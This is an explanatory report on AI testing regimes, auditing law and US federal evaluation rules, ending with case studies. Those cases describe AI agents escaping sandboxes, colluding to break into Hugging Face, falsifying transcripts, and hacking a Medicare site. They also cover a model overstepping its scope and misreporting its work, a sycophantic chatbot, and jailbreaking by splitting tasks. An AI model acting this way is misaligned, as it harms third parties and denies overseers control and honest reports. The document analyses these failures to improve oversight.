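Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box access (AL3) on a model with unpublished weights, so the case for AL3 rests mainly on research with models whose weights are published. Even with AL3, evaluators can't prove that a model lacks an ability. AL3 also doesn't make them independent in other respects, since a contract could still stop them from publishing.

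### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and Illinois

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company could have much more access and time, following a model through its training instead of getting a few days before release.

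Embedding evaluators in a company could also weaken their independence, because people who rely on the company for a desk, computing power and an annual renewal may hesitate to embarrass it. Outside evaluators already depend on developers to some extent. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Embedded evaluators would be much more useful if they could choose their own tests and publish their findings, and if the company couldn't remove them over unwelcome results.

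On 29 September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments for each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

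Illinois went further in July by enacting a law that requires independent audits of large frontier developers. These are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says no other state requires them. Cooley (2026) sees the law as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which companies must also have their disclosures verified.

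The table compares the three sets of rules that already have written terms. The Illinois terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | New York City | White House accord | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The employer pays an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or tool | Presumably the company pays | The developer pays, but not according to the result; neither may have a financial interest in the other |
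| Questions | The city prescribes bias figures but no pass mark | The companies will meet to set standards | The auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act, including its own safety framework |
| Access | Often depends on the vendor's goodwill | Unspecified in the four commitments | All materials "reasonably necessary", but the developer can restrict notes and insist on reading at its premises |
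| Publication | The employer posts the results | The auditor reports to a board committee | The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days |
| Consequences | No duty to stop using a biased tool | None in law | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has the strongest terms on payment and access, but its auditors will examine a company's conduct and need not test its models. Developers choose the thresholds in their own frameworks, though they must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. For example, a framework might require stronger safeguards if a model makes novices ten times as likely to produce a dangerous virus. If tests showed that the model made them five times as likely, and the developer followed its framework, the auditor could correctly report full compliance.

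A bad audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. The state's Attorney General can use it as evidence in a lawsuit, although even the Attorney General may get only a redacted copy. The maximum fine for a first violation equals 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. Developers may worry more about bad publicity, if readers can still understand from the redacted audit what went wrong.

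### Who has the skill and clearance

Some people doubt that independent evaluators can test whether a model can help with weapons at all. Hatheway, who favours independent testing, reports that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Government specialists may know which details of a weapon are hardest to get right, but they can't share classified knowledge with a university. Evaluators who draw out a model's full abilities may produce instructions that would be dangerous if they leaked.

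Leaving the work to security agencies would solve the clearance problem, but Hatheway does not consider such a review independent. An agency that carries out its own cyberattacks might also prefer to keep a model's new hacking methods secret. Hatheway is wary of the federal testing centre too, which calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

Security arrangements that other industries already use can partly address the objection. Charnock and colleagues suggest screening evaluators, having them work on the developer's premises, giving them temporary accounts and recording what they open. Illinois lets developers impose similar restrictions on auditors. These measures can't stop people from remembering what they read, but companies run the same risk with their own employees.

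Skill is also less concentrated than the objection implies. AISI, which isn't a developer, built the Zero Energy network. Active Site's laboratory trial used students and harmless materials, so its staff did not have to make a weapon.

Where testers do need secret knowledge, they could divide the work. Government specialists could write the questions and grade the answers. Outsiders could check, without reading the dangerous answers, that the developer set the threshold before testing, tested the model it released and reported every attempt. The objection is strongest for nuclear weapons, where the right answer may be classified and outsiders would have to trust the specialists' grading.

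### Auditing without an agreed standard

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking records, but there are no agreed standards for how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities or what score makes the model too dangerous. Some of the Act's terms are also vague. For example, DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act asks auditors to assess "internal controls" without defining the term.

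Independence still helps establish facts. An outside auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described and whether it left out any results. If she gets the model to break into a practice network, she has shown that it can, regardless of which safety standard is used. But she can't certify that a model is safe enough until somebody decides what counts as safe enough. If each auditor decides for herself, developers can hire the most lenient one.

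An agreed standard can still be a poor one. For hiring tools that score applicants, New York City has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The impact ratio, which is one group's share divided by the other's, is a perfect 1, yet an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would see no women. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

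Independence also depends on who writes the standard. *Auditing Work* recommends that governments define standards for auditors and suggests a supervisory body like the one that oversees US financial auditors. California passed laws in 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The companies that signed the White House accord plan to write their standards themselves. They know the technology best, but they would also be deciding how easily their own models pass. Crowell & Moring says the companies' meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A public body could consult the companies and still set the limits itself, as Starr wanted for nuclear power.

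## Two federal testing rules in the United States

The companies that signed the White House accord plan to write their own standards, but the US government has also made testing rules. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which led to rules for both kinds of test. Developers of the largest models had to report red-teaming results to the government, and federal agencies had to test the AI they used. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Agencies must still test their AI under a later rule, but the federal government now only invites developers to submit their models for review.

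### What the 2023 order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. According to the definition quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, these models have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform, or could easily be modified to perform, tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

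Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red teaming. Until it did so, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers:

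- making it easier for people outside governments to develop or use biological weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws
- influencing real or virtual events
- self-replication

A developer that had run no such tests would have had no results to report under this interim rule. The reporting section also set no pass mark and gave the government no power to stop a release.

For agencies, the order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, 150 days to write rules. OMB issued them on the last of those days, in a memo known as M-24-10. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions or actions affecting people's rights or safety. If a federal veterans' hospital had bought the triage assistant from the earlier example, it would have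 had to take these steps:

1. State the assistant's purpose and the benefit it expected, if possible as something measurable, such as shorter waits.
2. Test the assistant in conditions as close as possible to those of real use, taking account of feedback from nurses and patients.
3. Have officials who had not helped to develop the assistant review the results. They could work for the same agency.
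4. Monitor the assistant, and repeat the real-world test at least once a year and after any significant change.

This was domain validation. The agency was supposed to show through test results that the AI would bring the expected benefits and that its risks were under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI". For AI that affected people's rights, the agency also had to check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups.

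Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.

### The rule for agencies since 2025

On 3 April 2025, about ten weeks after the order behind M-24-10 was revoked, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21. Lynne Parker, a White House science official, said the new policies would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House (2025)). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much stayed the same. The new memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact" AI, and kept pre-deployment testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers.

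According to the memo, which AGORA's archive of AI policies lists as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), high-impact uses include those that significantly affect health, safety, civil rights, or access to jobs, housing and government services. The rule covers a use only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, but having a person approve each decision doesn't exempt it.

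The memo weakened the testing duty in several ways. Agencies must still plan tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and identify the expected benefits, but the minimum practices no longer include an instruction not to use an AI that fails to show those benefits. Suppose the veterans' hospital expected the assistant to help nurses recognise more urgent patients, and its tests found no improvement. Under M-24-10, the hospital should have given up the assistant. Under M-25-21, it would record the result, and an official could accept the risk by signing the assessment. A reviewer from the same agency must identify any concerns and pass them to that official, but has no veto.

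Agencies also no longer have to test for differences between demographic groups, although they must still assess effects on civil rights and plan how to prevent unlawful discrimination. They now set their own schedule for reassessment instead of repeating the real-world test every year.

Pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them and they are limited in scale and duration. Some exemption is necessary, because an agency can't learn how an AI performs in real use without using it. But the memo doesn't say how many people a pilot may include or how long it may last, so a hospital could treat thousands of patients in a single pilot.

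If a vendor won't give an agency access to its model, the agency can question the product and observe its answers, or send the vendor test data and receive the results. The agency would have to trust the vendor to report those results honestly. The vendor might also train the product on the test cases, and the memo encourages agencies to make sure it hasn't.

Critics disagree about whether such rules require too much or too little. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, considers M-25-21 more flexible than M-24-10. It found that agencies and vendors have trouble fitting the growing body of AI guidance into existing purchasing rules, particularly in deciding when during a purchase to assess the risks. Friedler (2026), in a law review article, defends both memos as concrete civil rights protections. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue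 that benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about how AI performs in the real world, and that the law should require continuing evaluation. M-25-21 requires monitoring only "where feasible", and a future administration could replace the memo as easily as this one replaced M-24-10.

### What agencies disclose about compliance

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact AI followed the minimum practices. Agencies must safely discontinue any use that doesn't comply. AI that should have met the old standard by December 2024 therefore had another 16 months to meet the new one.

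Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to report every high-impact use individually. They must also publish summaries of any waivers, and of any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition.

These disclosures are weak evidence of compliance because agencies assess their own AI and, like employers under New York City's hiring law, decide for themselves whether the rule applies. The public would learn little from an inventory that listed every high-impact use as compliant unless outside auditors checked a sample. The minimum practices also don't require agencies to publish test results, so a patient at the veterans' hospital might learn that it used a triage assistant but not how many urgent cases the assistant had missed.

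### A voluntary review of frontier models

Nothing immediately replaced the duty on developers. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not include every frontier developer.

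Anthropic's Mythos changed the administration's position, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. An early draft of a new order would have asked developers to submit models for up to 90 days of review. Technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought this was too long, and the final version allows 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that companies feared a 90-day review would slow their releases. Their concern was understandable, since a leading model typically keeps its lead for only about seven weeks. Cameron (2026) notes in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier proposal. Democratic lawmakers pointed out that he was adopting ideas he had previously rejected.

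Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review should work:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials.
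3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The 2023 order applied to models based on the computing power used to train them, while this one applies to models based on what they can do. A capability threshold is a better guide to danger because it can include a small model that is good at hacking. But the threshold is classified, so a developer can't be sure whether its model qualifies without asking. The new review also covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 order covered biological weapons and self-replication as well.

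Thirty days could be enough for a useful test, since the EU's code of practice recommends 20 business days, which is about as long. However, 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer less. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangers if it is too short, if its criteria are too narrow or if major developers refuse to take part. It also warns that attackers might target the sensitive information about models that the government would collect.

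Some companies worry that the review won't be voluntary in practice. TechTarget, a technology publisher, writes that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This might make developers hesitate to refuse an invitation to take part.

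The detailed framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised it, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It also objected that there were no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who would get early access to the most advanced models, and proposed that NIST publish some. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they work under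 Defense Department contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

The table compares the rule for agencies with the review of frontier models.

| | AI used by agencies (M-25-21) | Frontier models (Executive Order 14409) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal agencies, but not for national security systems; intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing practices | No developer has to take part |
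| Object tested | AI in a high-impact use | The model's cyber capabilities |
| Time | Before use, with monitoring and reassessment afterwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Tester | The agency, with a reviewer from its own staff | The federal government |
| Publication | A list of uses, and summaries of waivers and exempted uses | None required; the benchmark is classified |
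| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements | None needed, since a developer can decline |
| Failure | The agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply | The order doesn't require the developer to delay or change the model |

The two rules differ partly because a president can tell agencies how to use AI but generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for that authority. Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, don't have to follow M-25-21's testing practices for their own AI.

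### The federal testing centre

Before the 2026 order, the main federal body for testing frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre's condition on 8 November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was running it temporarily. The centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

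Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders can't check for such interference if the centre publishes nothing.

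The centre's purpose is also unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testers are for if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. But a government centre that depended on voluntary agreements could have the same problem. Executive Order 14409 also gives the leading role to security agencies and the Treasury, while NIST is only consulted. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

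### A bill to make the review mandatory

On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

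The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

This deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the government has too few testers. It would limit the choice of tests too. An uplift trial like the one in Boston, which took eight weeks in the laboratory, couldn't fit into 30 days and would barely fit into 60, even if the investigators had recruited all the participants beforehand. The NSA would probably have to rely on quicker proxy tasks and any trials the developer had already run.

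Gottheimer argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed might supply some of both. The bill had gone to two House committees, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

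## Whether each kind of test catches the other's failures

Under the American AI Security Act, government reviewers would check whether AI systems help with cyberattacks and weapons. They would have no reason to examine how a chatbot answers someone who is lonely or angry. Similarly, a hospital would not include a hacker in its trial of a triage assistant.

Some failures clearly need one particular kind of test to reveal them. Researchers at Michigan exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, and the Oxford trial showed that people did badly when using chatbots that did well on their own. No test of hacking would have revealed either problem. Other failures are harder to assign to one kind of test. Companies have described which tests they ran and what they found, but readers can only infer what a better test would have found, because nobody ran it.

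### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

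OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality generally gave good results.
- Experienced staff talked with the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
- In an *A/B test*, which compares two versions of a product among its users, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it.

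In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it also tested the update for dangerous capabilities, but such a test probably wouldn't have caught the problem. Asking a model for malicious code, for example, doesn't show whether it will tell an angry user that he is right.

The A/B test came much closer to domain validation, since it followed real people using the product. Its weakness was its endpoint, user approval, which OpenAI measured through ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI had also used those thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so in effect it was testing for the same approval it had partly trained the model to win. It suspects that training on the ratings weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

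The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. Such a test would have taken little work. Testers could write conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and count how often the model endorses it. If the old version endorsed 10 per cent of the plans and the new one 20 per cent, about 200 conversations with each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The test would probably have caught the fault, though it couldn't have shown whether anyone came to harm.

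Post-market surveillance did catch the fault. Two days after the release was complete, staff could see from early use and users' comments that something was wrong. They noticed quickly because the fault affected many conversations and was easy to see. OpenAI said it would in future block a release over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if users liked the model.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

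In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Other families have brought similar cases against OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. These are allegations, and a complaint can't show how often chatbots cause such harm.

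OpenAI already tested its models' answers to questions about suicide. But in the month of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A model with that weakness could still pass a test made of single questions. Testers could instead simulate conversations of several hundred messages and ask clinicians to grade them. This would probably reveal weakening safeguards, while a dangerous-capability evaluation probably wouldn't, because the alleged failure required no special skill.

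No trial could realistically measure the effect on deaths. Suppose 10 in 100,000 young people die by suicide each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase, investigators would have to follow more than 16 million people in each group for a year. They also couldn't ethically assign vulnerable teenagers to a chatbot they suspected of encouraging suicide.

A developer can search conversations for signs of distress much sooner than it could learn of a death. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged many of their son's messages and that nobody intervened. If so, the monitoring detected the danger, but the company had no adequate response.

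### Spies who used a programming tool

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) states with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

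Capability evaluations had given a general warning by showing that the cyber abilities of AI models had doubled in six months, but they couldn't show who would attack or when. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent and by claiming to be security staff testing defences. Testers who tried the same tricks would probably have found the weakness. Fixing it is harder than finding it because honest security staff make the same requests, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

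A trial of whether Claude Code helps programmers would almost certainly not have revealed the campaign. But an ordinary accuracy test could have found one fault that hindered the hackers. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the group had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to attacks carried out without human help. A developer that makes its model more truthful for customers may therefore also make it more useful to criminals.

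Monitoring found the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations, but some intrusions had already succeeded. If the hackers had run a model with published weights on their own computers, no developer would have seen their requests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. In July 2026 OpenAI was running many agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

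Instead, the agents exploited a shared internal service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, examined the agents' records. They reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

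The test itself was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others.

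Many agents had already worked out an answer they could submit. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version didn't. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about the scoring. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others declined.

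The evaluation showed a great deal about what the models could do, but OpenAI had no comparable test of whether they would attack outsiders in this setting until it made one afterwards. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This helps customers more than evaluators, who switch safeguards off on purpose. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack, because it would leave about seven of the 700 agents that took part, and a single agent started the main message board.

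A domain trial of a finished product would probably have missed the problem, because it would have used the normal safeguards and given the agents less time. But it might have helped to check that the tasks could be completed, as investigators do when they plan a domain trial. ExploitGym's users could then have removed or repaired the impossible ones.

OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. According to the company's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone or something had taken control of the shared service. Staff repaired the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected it with its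 own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company refined its monitoring methods with hindsight. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they did not do in June.

The outside investigators couldn't settle such questions. OpenAI chose the dates they examined, which excluded the events of May, and they did not check the company's own report. They accepted no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed, which is a reason for caution about relying on an agent's records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its own monitors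 read.

### A question about medical spending

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

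The task was ordinary research that a customer might request. A dangerous-capability evaluation would probably have shown that the model could break into a poorly protected website, but not that it would do so to answer a question about spending. A domain trial that graded only the answers might have given the agent full marks. To catch the failure, testers would have had to check how the agent got its information.

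Testers would also have needed a very large number of attempts. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. If 2 billion runs included 200 break-ins, or 1 in 10 million, then by the rule of three testers would need about 30 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Monitoring every run is a more realistic way to find such behaviour than a separate trial.

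Monitoring did find this case, but slowly. The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's staff had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed a public inbox for reports of security flaws, and government staff noticed the message the next day. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

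OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. The Australian government is considering making such warnings compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The Medicare case is a good argument for compulsory warnings, since the victim hadn't noticed the breach and OpenAI took four weeks to report it.

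### When the test does the harm

Both break-ins happened during evaluations, and the organisations affected had not agreed to take part. In medicine, an ethics committee reviews a trial beforehand, patients consent, and an independent committee can often stop the trial if people come to harm. Evaluators of AI can't ask permission from everyone whose website an escaped agent might reach, so they need to show before they begin that the model will stay inside the test environment.

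This is difficult because testers have to contain abilities they have not yet measured. One solution is to increase an agent's working time in stages and examine the records after each one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned, so short runs might have given an early warning with less danger.

Leaving all the safeguards on would make a test safer but could hide what the model can do. Monitoring mostly avoids this conflict, because a monitor that only watches doesn't affect the score unless somebody has to stop the run. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

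An alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor flagged this after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. At that average pace, agents could take more than 700 actions in the two and a half hours after an alert.

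Moving tests outside the company doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, ran hacking challenges that it meant to keep offline, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. Giving up such tests would also be a poor remedy, because developers would release models without knowing what the models can do.

### A reliability failure treated as a hazard

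In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to the user (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

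A customer would call an agent unreliable if it bought a plane ticket without permission when she had only asked it to compare prices. The same tendency to act without permission becomes a hazard when the agent can hack, because it could break into a computer system.

Probably neither a simple domain trial nor a simple capability evaluation would have stopped the release. A trial that counted completed tasks would have favoured the new model, and a hacking test would have measured its skill but not whether it followed instructions. OpenAI found the problem by testing the model's tendency to exceed its scope.

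AISI had tested for the same tendency in GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. The tests simulated *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued even after being told explicitly that unlisted targets were off limits.

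Customers would see different rates. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But the gap between the two models suggests that models don't become more obedient as they become more skilled. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The table compares the six cases. "Probably" marks an inference.

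| Failure | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Domain validation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Probably no help | An A/B test missed it; a test of bad advice would probably have caught it | Caught it within days of release |
| Alleged encouragement of self-harm | Probably no help | Long simulated conversations would probably reveal weak safeguards | The Raines allege that it raised flags and nobody acted |
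| Espionage with Claude Code | Showed the growing ability, but not the attack | Probably no help | Caught it after some intrusions |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The evaluation led to the break-in; OpenAI tested propensity only afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Raised alerts beforehand, but staff let testing continue |
| Break-in at Medicare | Would probably have shown the ability, but not the tendency | Would probably have missed it, unless testers checked how the agent got its data | Found it about eight weeks later |
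| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its scope | A test of skill alone would probably have missed it | A count of finished tasks would probably have favoured the model; tests of scope caught the fault | Not needed, because OpenAI didn't release the model |

### Whether to merge the two regimes

A single regime would review both kinds of evidence together before a release. The agent incidents are the best argument for it. Because the Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, hacking testers had no reason to study it, and the people grading the research weren't prompted to look for hacking. A joint review could require testers to search the records of ordinary tasks for break-ins and the records of hacking tests for disobedience. It could also save money by using the same runs for both purposes.

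When the two kinds of testing are run separately, one can also have more power to block a release than the other. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update, the results of a malicious-use test could block a release, but the company used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. A combined review could give both kinds of failure the same weight.

The same incident is an argument against merging. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, even though its expert testers had doubts. In a merged review, popularity or proven benefits could likewise outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, whereas separate limits would prevent this.

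There are also practical objections to merging the two kinds of review. Evaluators have to keep some results about weapons and hacking secret, but patients and hospitals need to see how well a medical product works. The NSA's specialists aren't qualified to judge advice about chest pain. The timing also differs, because firms may keep building products on a model for years after its release. A merged review would either delay the model until somebody had tested an impossible number of uses or approve it with most of them untested.

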